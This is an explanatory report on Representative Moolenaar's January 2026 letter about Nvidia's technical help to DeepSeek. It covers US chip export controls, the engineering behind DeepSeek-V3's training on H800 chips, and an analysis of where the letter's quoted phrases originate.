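# The January 2026 Moolenaar letter on Nvidia's technical help to DeepSeek

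## The letter in brief, and the people, chips and rules behind it

On January 28, 2026, Representative John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the American chip designer Nvidia and the Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) company DeepSeek. Moolenaar said that Nvidia's records show its technical staff helping DeepSeek train AI models more efficiently, and that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), now use DeepSeek's models (House Select Committee on China, 2026). He asked Lutnick's department for guidance that would keep Nvidia's H200 chip away from military users, and for rules on the risks of using Chinese AI models in the United States. Earlier that month, the US government had allowed sales of the H200, a powerful chip, to approved Chinese buyers.

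Moolenaar did not accuse Nvidia of breaking the law. By his account, DeepSeek looked like a civilian research lab when Nvidia worked with it, was not on any US blacklist, and got the standard support any commercial partner would get. He argues that if Nvidia could not foresee what would become of DeepSeek's work, its assurances about the buyers of the H200, a stronger chip, deserve little trust. The strength of that argument depends partly on dates and technical details, such as which chips Nvidia could lawfully sell to China in a given month and what its engineers could add to a chip already sold.

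### The Select Committee and the Commerce Department

Moolenaar's committee deals with strategic competition between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party, and is usually called the Select Committee. *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (Hudiburg, 2025), a report from the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress, describes its powers. The House re-established the committee in January 2025 for the two years of that Congress to recommend policy against economic, technological, security and ideological threats from the Chinese Communist Party. The Speaker may appoint up to 24 members, 11 of them in consultation with the minority leader. The committee can hold public hearings, subpoena testimony and documents, and publish its findings. It has no legislative authority and cannot write export rules.

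The House Select Committee on China's *Rules of the Select Committee* allows the chair to issue subpoenas without a vote, but a committee report needs a majority at a meeting, and members who disagree may file dissenting views. Moolenaar alone signed the January letter, which is not a committee report, and its interpretation of Nvidia's documents is his own. He wrote that the committee had requested those documents from the company, and did not mention a subpoena.

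Lutnick's department has the power to act on the letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs US export controls under a 2018 law. It writes the regulations, decides on licences and can take measures against particular companies. It can control more than goods. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) also lists software, technology and some activities of Americans. That has some bearing here because, by Moolenaar's account, Nvidia gave DeepSeek know-how, though he did not say that the help had needed a licence. His request about Chinese AI models went to a separate Commerce office, the Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services (OICTS), which can restrict foreign information technology inside the United States on security grounds. Lutnick was not obliged to act on either request.

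### Nvidia, DeepSeek and High-Flyer

Nvidia designs graphics processing units, or GPUs, which do many calculations in parallel. GPUs were first made for drawing images and are now the main chips for training and running AI models. Jensen Huang co-founded the company in 1993 and is its chief executive. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that the government sets policy and Nvidia's responsibility is to comply fully. He also said that the United States gains when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology. That second belief partly explains why a chip company would lend engineers to a Chinese lab. Moolenaar quotes Nvidia as saying that the purpose of the relationship was to promote an "ecosystem flywheel", meaning that as more developers build their software around Nvidia's chips, the chips become more useful to other developers.

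DeepSeek is a Hangzhou company founded by Liang Wenfeng and owned by a hedge fund, High-Flyer. It released its general model, DeepSeek-V3, in December 2024. DeepSeek-R1, which is built on V3 and works through a problem in steps before answering, followed in January 2025. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper that carried the Reuters report on Moolenaar's letter, the two models shook markets because they rivalled some of the best American systems and DeepSeek had developed them with far less computing power.

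Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download the trained model and run it on their own machines. An army hospital or a police bureau can therefore use DeepSeek's work without signing a contract with DeepSeek, and possibly without its knowledge. Drawing conclusions about the company from the PLA's use of its models requires further evidence.

### Training, running and the GPU hour

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, software has the model predict what comes next in a stretch of text, measures the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, repeating this over trillions of fragments of text. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, doesn't change the parameters. The chips do one pass of arithmetic for each fragment of the answer. Training a large model occupies a great many chips for weeks or months,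 while inference needs far fewer at a time but continues for as long as anybody uses the model. Moolenaar's case involves both, since the help he describes in most detail concerned training and the military use is mostly inference.

The size of a training run is usually measured in GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one GPU working for one hour. According to an Nvidia record that Moolenaar quotes, the full training of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours on the H800, a chip that Nvidia made for China. Jiang's *DeepSeek paper offers new details on how it used 2,048 Nvidia chips* gives the number of chips as 2,048. That works out to about 1,361 hours per chip, or 57 days if the chips ran without stopping. A weak chip does less arithmetic in an hour than a strong one, so a figure in GPU hours means little without the name of the chip.

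When 2,048 chips share the work, each handles a different part of the text or of the model, and the chips have to exchange results at every step before they can go on. A chip waiting for data sits idle, but that time still counts toward its GPU hours. The speed of the links between chips therefore matters as well as the speed of each chip, because a cluster of fast processors on slow links can spend much of its time idle.

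Faster links are the obvious fix for slow ones, but better software can also help by sending less data, or by sending it while the chips are calculating something else. Nvidia can help with such software because its engineers know in detail how the hardware moves data. The term "co-design" appears in the Nvidia record that Moolenaar quotes, and it means fitting the model, the training software and the use of the hardware to one another's limits. If such work succeeds, a chip with slowed links does more than the people who ordered the slowing expected.

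### The export controls of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first broad controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) later restated the aim, which was to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernization and surveillance. Moolenaar's letter concerns both, since he wrote that Chinese police forces also use DeepSeek's models. The rule covered a chip only if it reached two limits. The first was a processing score of 4,800, which BIS calculates by multiplying a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. The second was the ability to exchange 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Exporters needed a licence to send chips that reached both limits to China,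 and BIS would presume against granting one.

Nvidia's best chip at the time, the H100, exceeded both limits. It performs roughly 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of about 15,800, more than three times the limit of 4,800. To get under that limit, Nvidia would have had to cut the chip's computing speed by more than two-thirds. It slowed the links instead, which hurt performance much less. In March 2023, Nvidia said that it had modified the H100 for the Chinese market as the H800, and that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using it, according to Asia Financial. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100 in the formats that matter for AI, but its links are less than half as fast.

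This was legal, as CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes. CSET adds that Nvidia had designed its Chinese chips specifically around the link limit. BIS later judged that such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability", and on October 17, 2023 it announced a new rule that dropped the link-speed test. Under this rule, a data-centre chip needs a licence if its score is 4,800 or more, or if its score is at least 1,600 and its performance density (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. Somewhat weaker chips fall under a lighter procedure, in which the exporter notifies BIS and waits for its decision.

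The H800 had always been far above the old calculation limit of 4,800, and only its slow links had kept it out of the first rule. Once BIS dropped the link test, that limit was enough to catch the chip. Officials presented the density test as the one that would catch the H800, according to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily, but that cannot be quite right. The density test is meant to stop a buyer from assembling the same power out of many smaller chips.

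Nvidia (2023) named the H100 and the H800 among the affected products in a stock exchange filing on the day of the announcement. The rule was due to take effect on November 17, but on October 23 the government told Nvidia that the controls on its data-centre chips applied immediately, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). Nvidia could therefore ship the H800 to China without a licence for about seven months.

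Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, stayed just within the new rule, as the H800 had with the old one. Because the new rule no longer tested link speed, Nvidia restored the faster links and reduced the chip's computing power. The H20 scores about 2,370, just below the 2,400 at which the notification procedure begins for chips of moderate density. Nvidia (2025) told investors that the government informed it on April 9, 2025, that the H20 also needed a licence for China.

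The table compares the four chips. The figures are rounded and are for the version of each chip used in large servers.

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Memory | Links to other chips in the same server | Export to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 80 GB | 900 GB/s | Licence needed since 2022, with a presumption of refusal |
| H800 | 989 | 80 GB | 400 GB/s | Free of licence from March 2023 to October 23, 2023; since then as for the H100 |
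| H20 | 148 | 96 GB | 900 GB/s | Free of licence until April 9, 2025; licence needed since |
| H200 | 989 | 141 GB | 900 GB/s | Presumption of refusal until January 2026; since then BIS reviews each application, on conditions |

The H200 is more powerful than the H800, as news reports usually say, because it has more memory and its links run at full speed, not because it is better at arithmetic. The extra memory helps most with running large models. A buyer in DeepSeek's position would no longer have to work around the H800's slower links, which Moolenaar says Nvidia's engineers helped DeepSeek to do. But in November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

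The 2023 rule had two limits that matter for DeepSeek. It extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they took delivery, but CSET pointed out at the time that they could still rent time on advanced chips from foreign cloud providers. The rule also covered only shipments, not chips already in China, and CSET expected Chinese companies to fall back on stocks they had imported earlier. Jiang reported that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had such a stock of H800s.

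## How DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 2,048 H800 chips in 2024

DeepSeek described the training of V3 in two papers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) attributed the low cost to "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", where "algorithms" mostly means the design of the model and "frameworks" means the training software. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) covered the same run from the hardware side and added measurements of its speed.

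V3 was cheap to train mainly because its design needs about a tenth of the arithmetic of a large conventional model. But that design also makes the chips exchange far more data, and much of DeepSeek's engineering went into keeping this exchange from delaying the arithmetic. According to Moolenaar, Nvidia helped with some of that engineering.

The cluster had 256 servers, or nodes, with eight H800s in each. NVLink, Nvidia's own connection, carried data between the eight chips inside a node. InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers, carried data between nodes. Of these two links, Nvidia slowed NVLink to make the H800.

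### The mixture of experts

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a conventional "dense" model, every token passes through all the parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only a small part of the model.

Each of V3's 61 layers has an attention part, where a token picks up information from earlier tokens, and a second part that processes each token separately. In all but the first three layers, DeepSeek replaced the second part with 257 small networks called experts. Every token goes through the same one, the shared expert. A small component called the router scores the other 256 for each token, picks the eight with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs in proportion to those scores. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them, or 5.5%,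 for each token.

As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so this comes to 222 billion operations per token. Zhao and colleagues give a fuller count of about 250 billion per token for passages of 4,096 tokens.

Training also requires keeping all 671 billion parameters in memory. At two bytes each, they take up about 1,340 gigabytes, while an H800 holds 80, and training needs several times more room for intermediate results. So DeepSeek divided the layers into 16 consecutive stages, each on its own group of chips, and spread the 256 experts of every layer over 64 chips in eight nodes, four experts to a chip. A token usually needs experts on several other chips, so the software has to send it to them and bring back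 the results. It does this in 58 layers for each of trillions of tokens.

The router can also slow training by sending too many tokens to a few experts, because the other chips have to wait for the ones that hold those experts. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus. After every training step, the software lowered the bonus of each overloaded expert by 0.001 and raised that of each underused one by the same amount. The bonus affected only which experts the router picked, not how much weight their answers got, so it interfered less with what the model learned. DeepSeek also kept a very weak penalty to prevent extreme imbalances within a single passage.

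### The limit of four nodes per token

The H800's NVLink has a nominal bandwidth of 400 GB/s, or 200 GB/s in each direction. DeepSeek could use about 160 GB/s of that 200. InfiniBand gives each chip 50 GB/s, so data moves about 3.2 times faster inside a node than between nodes.

If a token's eight experts sit in eight different nodes, the chip has to send eight copies of the token over InfiniBand, the slower link. If two of the experts share a node, one copy is enough for both, because the receiving chip can pass it to its neighbour over NVLink. InfiniBand traffic therefore depends on the number of nodes a token visits rather than the number of experts.

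DeepSeek designed the model to limit traffic between nodes. It split each layer's experts into eight groups of 32, one group per node, and allowed each token to visit at most four nodes. For each token, the router ranks the nodes by the scores of their best experts, keeps the top four, and picks eight experts from those nodes. Zhao and colleagues explain that this halves InfiniBand traffic compared with the worst case, in which the eight experts are on eight different nodes.

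Forwarding a token within a node adds almost no time, because NVLink can pass it to about 3.2 chips in the time InfiniBand takes to deliver one copy. DeepSeek calculated that each token could have used up to 13 experts (four nodes times 3.2) without increasing communication time, but each uses only eight.

This is the clearest case of co-design in the two papers. DeepSeek limited the router's choice of experts because of the speed of its cables. A designer concerned only with the model's quality would have let the router choose the eight best experts wherever they were.

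### Hiding communication behind computation

Even with the four-node limit, moving tokens between nodes took about as long as the calculations, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. If the chips had alternated between calculating and sending, they would have spent around half their time sending. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a paper by Nvidia's engineers on the company's own training software, reports that without optimization this traffic can take up to 60% of training time in models of V3's type.

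DeepSeek addressed this with a schedule it named DualPipe. Training involves a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, in which the software works out how each parameter should change. Both passes alternate between calculating and communicating. In the forward pass, a chip calculates attention, sends the tokens to their experts (the "dispatch"), runs the experts it holds, and sends the results back (the "combine"). The backward pass has the same four parts in reverse order.

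DualPipe pairs the forward pass of one small batch of text with the backward pass of another. While the first batch's tokens are on the network, the chip calculates for the second, and then the two swap. Neither batch finishes sooner, but the chip always has something to calculate. When communication and computation take about equal time, nearly all of the communication can happen during computation. If communication took twice as long as computation, half of it would not overlap. The four-node limit and DualPipe therefore depend on each other, because the limit keeps traffic low enough for the schedule to overlap it with computation.

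For this to work, each chip needs a forward and a backward batch at the same time. DeepSeek did this by feeding batches into the 16 stages from both ends, which also reduces another source of idle time. In an ordinary pipeline, the last stage is idle until the first batch reaches it, and the first stage runs out of work before the others finish. Engineers call these gaps bubbles. In the standard schedule, their length is proportional to one less than the number of stages, which is 15 for DeepSeek's 16 stages. In DualPipe, it is proportional to one less than half the number of stages, which is seven. DualPipe requires every chip to hold two sets of parameters, but this took up little extra memory because the experts were spread over 64 chips.

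Zhao and colleagues timed one training step at 19.93 seconds. The chips still sat idle for 2.06 seconds of it, or about 10%, in gaps called bubbles. Forward and backward passes overlapped for 13.95 seconds.

Sending data also uses part of the chip. An H800 has 132 processing units, called streaming multiprocessors, and DeepSeek set aside 20 of them for communication kernels, the small programs that move the data. Some threads on these units send tokens over InfiniBand, others forward arriving tokens to NVLink, and others receive them. The software shifts threads between these three jobs as the load changes. DeepSeek wrote parts of this code with custom instructions in PTX, Nvidia's low-level language for its chips, so that data transfers would interfere less with calculations on the other 112 units.

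DeepSeek set aside 20 of each chip's processing units, or 15%, for communication between chips to avoid losing around half of its training time. This was worthwhile, but the engineers were not happy with it because the parts of those units that multiply matrices sat idle throughout. In its technical report, DeepSeek asked chip makers to build separate hardware for communication.

### Training with 8-bit numbers

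Most developers at the time trained large models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplication, which makes up the bulk of the arithmetic, in an 8-bit format called FP8. An H800 can in theory multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Smaller numbers also take up less memory and halve the traffic from sending tokens to their experts. DeepSeek sent the experts' results back in 16 bits because it considered that step too sensitive to lower precision.

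Nvidia's software had supported FP8 training for some time, but according to Zhao and colleagues, no openly released large model had used it before V3. Training in FP8 presents two difficulties, and the H800 partly causes the second.

An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so it covers a narrow range. Engineers usually scale a whole table of numbers so that the largest one just fits. But if one number is far bigger than the rest, the scaling pushes the others so close to zero that their differences are lost. DeepSeek scaled small groups separately, so an outlier affects only the numbers in its own group. The groups were 128 numbers each for the data flowing through the model and blocks of 128 by 128 for the parameters.

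The other difficulty is that sums lose precision. Multiplying two matrices means summing thousands of small products, and software normally keeps the running total in 32 bits. DeepSeek found that the H800's matrix hardware keeps only about 14 bits when it works in FP8, so the last digits of each new product are lost as the total grows. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the largest error was nearly 2%, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*.

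DeepSeek could not change the hardware, so it moved some of the addition to the chip's general-purpose cores. After every 128 products, the software takes the partial sum out of the matrix hardware and adds it to a 32-bit total in those cores. It applies the scaling factors at the same point. Moving the sums would slow the multiplication, but the H800 can run two groups of threads at once, so one group multiplies while the other moves its sums. DeepSeek chose 128 because it was the shortest interval that improved accuracy without adding much time.

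The parts of the model most sensitive to low precision, including attention and the router, stayed in 16 or 32 bits, as did the master copy of the parameters. To check the method, DeepSeek trained two smaller models, of about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, in both FP8 and 16-bit. The prediction error of each model's two versions differed by less than 0.25%, which is within the normal variation between training runs.

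V3 also uses multi-head latent attention, a technique from DeepSeek's previous model that compresses the data the model stores about earlier tokens. V3 stores 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's largest Llama model. This compression helps mostly when people run the model and has little effect on the GPU hours needed for training.

### How 2.788 million GPU hours add up

DeepSeek reported that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU hours. It trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the main stage, called pre-training, took

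180,000 × 14.8 = 2,664,000 GPU hours.

Divided among 2,048 chips, that is 1,301 hours each, or 54 days.

The measurements in the second paper agree with the first paper's figure of 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens. For most of the run, each training step covered 15,360 passages of up to 4,096 tokens, or about 63 million tokens. At 19.93 seconds per step, the cluster could complete 4,336 steps and process 273 billion tokens a day. At that rate, a trillion tokens takes 3.67 days, or 180,000 GPU hours on 2,048 chips.

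The total is exactly the rate times the number of tokens, so DeepSeek probably calculated it that way rather than adding up logged hours. If so, it may leave out time lost to faulty hardware and restarts, though probably not much, since DeepSeek said it never had to go back to an earlier version of the model and repeat part of the training.

Two shorter stages followed pre-training. DeepSeek first trained the model to handle longer texts, up to 32,000 tokens and then up to 128,000. This context extension took 119,000 GPU hours for about 126 billion tokens, roughly five times as many hours per token as pre-training. This is partly because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so longer passages need more computation per token. Post-training, which turns the raw model into an assistant that follows instructions, took another 5,000 GPU hours. Including pre-training, the total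 was 2.788 million GPU hours.

Many people doubted these numbers when they came out. *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, checked them using the rule of six operations per parameter per token. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, training would take about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI concluded that the reported hours were "if anything high" for a model of this design. Over 2.664 million GPU hours, each chip would have averaged about 340 trillion operations per second, or 17% of its 1,979 trillion peak for 8-bit numbers, so DeepSeek could have claimed fewer hours without exceeding the chips' limits.

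### What the $5.576 million leaves out

DeepSeek multiplied the 2.788 million GPU hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour and got $5.576 million. This number became famous, wrongly, as the cost of building V3. Directly below its cost table, DeepSeek wrote that the amount covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and test runs on "architectures, algorithms, or data".

Those exclusions are large. The four-node limit, DualPipe and the FP8 method all had to work before the 54 days could start, and the FP8 tests alone required training two smaller models on about a trillion tokens. *How DeepSeek Did It*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists other costs that critics found missing, including salaries, buying and labelling data, and failed runs. DeepSeek also used an early reasoning model from its R1 series to teach V3 in post-training, and the cost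 of making that model seems to be missing too, since the 5,000 GPU hours for post-training look far too few to include it.

The best-known challenge came from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, whose *DeepSeek Debates* put the cost of DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. The firm believed DeepSeek had access to around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, along with H20s. It also noted that DeepSeek shared these chips with High-Flyer, its parent fund, and that the two used them for trading and running models as well as research.

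The two figures measure different things, though news reports often treat them as contradictory. SemiAnalysis estimated the cost of owning and running a whole fleet of chips for years, while DeepSeek priced eight weeks on a small part of such a fleet. Overclock3D's *Researchers reveal real development costs of DeepSeek* quotes a passage in which SemiAnalysis treated the $6 million as the GPU cost of the pre-training run and only a portion of the total.

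A third figure, 50,000 "Hopper" GPUs, added to the confusion. Hopper is a generation of Nvidia chips, and heise online's *DeepSeek* suggested that people had mistaken a mixed stock of H100s, H800s and H20s for 50,000 H100s. The same article says the $1.6 billion was for servers with 60,000 GPUs in all, or about $27,000 per GPU. At that price, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would have cost around $55 million. This estimate is rough because the chips varied in price, but it gives an idea of what it costs to buy the hardware for a "$5.6 million" training run.

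The GPU hours are more useful than either dollar figure for judging export controls, because they show how much access to restricted chips a model of this quality required, whatever DeepSeek paid for them. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could have connected 16,384 GPUs, but that DeepSeek installed just over two thousand because of "policy and regulatory constraints." If so, the controls limited the size of the cluster. This is compatible with SemiAnalysis' larger estimate, since the firm thought the chips were spread over several places and had other uses.

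### The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B

People most often compared V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest openly released model at the time, which came out in July 2024. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out in *DeepSeek v3* that Meta had used 11 times as many GPU hours to train its model on about the same amount of text. V3 also scored higher on most tests.

Meta's own documents confirm the figures. The model card on Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* page lists 30.84 million H100 GPU hours for the 405-billion-parameter version and 39.3 million for all three sizes together. It gives the training data as about 15 trillion tokens, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the series, gives a more exact 15.6 trillion. The H100 and the H800 calculate at the same speed, so their GPU hours are comparable.

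Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so every token uses all 405 billion parameters. Meta chose this design over a mixture of experts to make training as stable as possible.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
| GPU hours | 2.664 million (pre-training) | 30.84 million | 11.6 |
| GPU hours per trillion tokens | 180,000 | 1,977,000 | 11.0 |
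| Computation per token | 250 GFLOPs | 2,448 GFLOPs | 9.8 |

The last row, which comes from Zhao and colleagues, makes it possible to estimate where the saving came from. Per token, Llama took 11.0 times as many GPU hours. It also needed 9.8 times as much arithmetic per token. Dividing the first number by the second leaves 1.12, which is the part that DeepSeek gained by getting more arithmetic out of each GPU hour. The full factor of 11.6 then breaks down as

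9.8 (sparser model) × 1.12 (throughput per chip) × 1.05 (fewer tokens) ≈ 11.6.

The sparser model accounts for about 93% of the saving, throughput for 5%, and less text for 2%, measured on a logarithmic scale so that factors that multiply can be added.

This is an estimate, and the throughput factor of 1.12 is its least certain part. It implies that Meta's chips averaged 344 trillion operations per second and DeepSeek's 386 trillion. But Meta measured between 380 and 430 trillion while training was running. The hours on its model card probably include interruptions and other work, which DeepSeek's calculated total may not. The factor also depends on how many operations are counted per token. Nvidia counts about 2,650 GFLOPs per token for longer passages in its benchmark for Llama 3.1 405B, which lowers the factor to 1.04. The safest reading is that the two companies got about the same amount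 of arithmetic out of each chip.

Training a dense model of Llama's size on 14.8 trillion tokens would have taken DeepSeek about 26 million GPU hours, assuming each chip performed 385 trillion operations per second. On its 2,048 chips, that would be nearly a year and a half.

### Why the communication work was still necessary

The work on DualPipe and the kernels was important even if 93% of the saving came from the sparser model, because a sparse model is much harder to run at normal speed than a dense one. It has far more parameters to spread over the cluster and far less arithmetic per token to keep the chips busy while data moves. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that matrix multiplication, which GPUs do best, took up about 70% of the running time for Llama 405B but less than 50% for DeepSeek-V3.

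Meta reached 380 to 430 trillion operations per second per chip using 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek reached 385 trillion while doing most of its multiplication in 8 bits, which doubles the chip's peak speed. That is 39% of the 16-bit peak, the usual measure, but only 19% of the 8-bit peak. DeepSeek needed both the faster number format and the overlap of communication with computation just to match the speed of Meta's dense model.

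The timings allow a rough estimate of how long V3's pre-training would have taken without the overlap, which the papers do not include. The overlapped phase took 13.95 of the 19.93 seconds in each step. If communication takes as long as computation and the chips had done one after the other, that phase would have lasted about twice as long, and the whole step about 34 seconds. Throughput would have dropped to around 226 trillion operations per second, and pre-training would have taken about 4.5 million GPU hours instead of 2.66 million. The true figure might be somewhat lower, because the 20 communication units could have helped with the calculations. If communication took 60% of the time, the upper figure in Nvidia's paper, the total would be about 6.7 million GPU hours.

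Low utilization is still common with sparse models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a figure of 21% of the 16-bit peak for one such model on Nvidia's much newer B300 chips, even after optimization. A lower percentage is easier to accept on a far faster chip, but the figure suggests that 39% takes effort to reach.

This work may have been less of a response to the H800 in particular than many accounts suggest. The slowest links in DeepSeek's cluster were the InfiniBand connections between nodes, which the export rules had not slowed. Meta's H100 cluster had links of the same nominal speed between its nodes, 400 gigabits per second (50 GB/s). DeepSeek would have needed something like DualPipe on H100s as well. Nvidia's current training software includes DeepEP, a communication library that DeepSeek released, and uses it on chips with full-speed links. On H100s, that software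 reached 368 trillion operations per second with a model of V3's design, close to what DeepSeek got from H800s.

The slower NVLink shaped V3 in two ways. It left less capacity for forwarding tokens inside a node, and so less margin for balancing traffic between the two kinds of link. It also ruled out tensor parallelism, a common method that splits each matrix over several chips and needs very fast links between them. Meta used this method across the eight chips of a server, but DeepSeek judged it too inefficient on the H800. DeepSeek had to fit the model into memory by other means, such as calculating some intermediate results twice instead of storing them.

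The estimates above put a rough limit on how many GPU hours outside help with the training software could have saved. By these estimates, hiding the communication cut DeepSeek's GPU hours by about 40% to 60%. Without it, V3 would still have needed only a fifth to a seventh as many GPU hours as Llama. The larger saving came from using a sparse model, a choice DeepSeek had already made for V3's predecessor.

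## What Nvidia did for DeepSeek between June 2024 and May 2025

Nearly everything known about Nvidia's help to DeepSeek comes from one page of Moolenaar's letter (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), which quotes a few phrases from records that Nvidia gave his committee. According to Moolenaar, Nvidia's "technology development personnel" helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently. He also writes that Nvidia proposed offering DeepSeek as a NIM, Nvidia's packaged form of an AI model for companies, and used DeepSeek-R1 to write kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU.

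Only the help with training concerns how DeepSeek built its models. For the NIM and the kernels, Nvidia worked with a finished model that anyone could download. The training help also has the least published evidence, because the longest phrase Moolenaar quotes about it is eleven words long and DeepSeek had already published those words.

Nvidia almost certainly gave DeepSeek some technical help. Moolenaar has seen the records, and Nvidia's statement to Reuters about the letter dealt with China's military and did not dispute the technical support. It remains unclear how much the support contributed.

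### The records and their dates

News reports differ on the period the records cover. Reuters put it at 2024 in *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026), which The Standard also carried. Bloomberg said the records include communications from June 2024 to May 2025. Bloomberg's dates fit the letter better. Moolenaar quotes Nvidia material about DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released on January 20, 2025, so at least that material is probably from 2025.

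These dates don't show when the two companies began or stopped working together. The committee wrote to Nvidia in April 2025 to ask about its chip sales, according to MLex's *House report says DeepSeek is national security threat* (2025). The records may end in May 2025 only because Nvidia was then collecting documents to answer the committee. The starting date could likewise come from the wording of a request.

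Nvidia's known help cannot explain DeepSeek's choice of a sparse model, which accounts for most of V3's saving in training compute over Llama. DeepSeek had already used the same mixture of experts and compressed attention in its previous model, DeepSeek-V2, which it published in May 2024, just before the earliest of these communications. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes both as "thoroughly validated" in V2.

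DeepSeek released V3 on December 26, 2024. The full training took about 57 days, so it must have started by the end of October. That leaves roughly five months between the first known communications and the latest possible start, which is long enough for outside engineers to improve communication code or help with 8-bit arithmetic. Later help could still have fixed problems during the run or made the finished model faster to use, but it could not have affected the software DeepSeek started with.

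The committee does not appear to have published the records. Its press release on the letter, *Moolenaar* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), provides only the letter. On December 4, 2026, two House committees released the transcript of an interview with Jensen Huang under oath. The Select Committee on the CCP highlighted six excerpts in its press release, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), and none of them concerns the support for DeepSeek.

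### Where the quotations come from

Three of the phrases Moolenaar quotes have counterparts in texts that were public a year before he wrote. Two are in DeepSeek's report on V3. The third closely resembles a sentence in NVIDIA's developer blog post *Automating GPU Kernel Generation with DeepSeek-R1 and Inference Time Scaling*.

| Phrase in Moolenaar's letter | Public counterpart | How close |
|---|---|---|
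| "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, introduction, December 2024 | Word for word |
| "DeepSeek-V3 requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training" | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, abstract, December 2024 | Word for word |
| "automatically generating GPU attention kernels without explicit programming" | NVIDIA, developer blog, February 2025 | Nearly the same words |
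| "offering DeepSeek as an NVIDIA NIM" | Nvidia's announcement of the product, January 30, 2025 | Same offer, no known matching text |

The co-design phrase matters most because it is the only quotation that describes how the training became more efficient. In its report, DeepSeek credits the low training cost to "our optimized co-design". Moolenaar drops "our" and writes that Nvidia's personnel helped DeepSeek achieve its gains "through an" optimized co-design, which turns DeepSeek's description of its own work into a description of work done with Nvidia.

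"Co-design" means designing the parts of a system together, which one company can do alone. DeepSeek's engineers used the term for their own work before V3. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier DeepSeek paper, *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*, which has "software-hardware co-design" in its subtitle. It describes a cluster of about 10,000 older Nvidia chips, for which the company had written its own communication software.

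Readers unfamiliar with the term "co-design" could easily think it means that two companies designed something together. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) can be read that way, and the article's opening attributes the phrase to Nvidia and applies it to R1. The confusion about the model starts with Moolenaar, who says the records show how Nvidia helped DeepSeek "dramatically improve R1" and then gives figures for V3. The 2.788 million GPU hours do not include the further training that turned V3 into R1.

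Moolenaar says the sentence about GPU hours comes from "internal reporting", and there is no reason to doubt that he found it in Nvidia's files. The simplest explanation is that an Nvidia employee copied it from DeepSeek's abstract into an email or a summary for managers, since a company would naturally circulate news that a well-known model had been trained so cheaply on its chips. DeepSeek could also have shared a draft with Nvidia before publication, which would suggest a much closer relationship. The document's date would probably show which explanation is right, but Moolenaar doesn't give it.

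Even if Nvidia copied DeepSeek's words, its engineers may still have contributed to the work. An internal report could begin with DeepSeek's results and then list Nvidia's contributions to them, and Moolenaar's sentence about "technology development personnel" may summarize such a list. But the quotations alone don't show how much Nvidia helped, because they would likely appear in its files whether its engineers had rewritten half of DeepSeek's communication code or answered a few emails.

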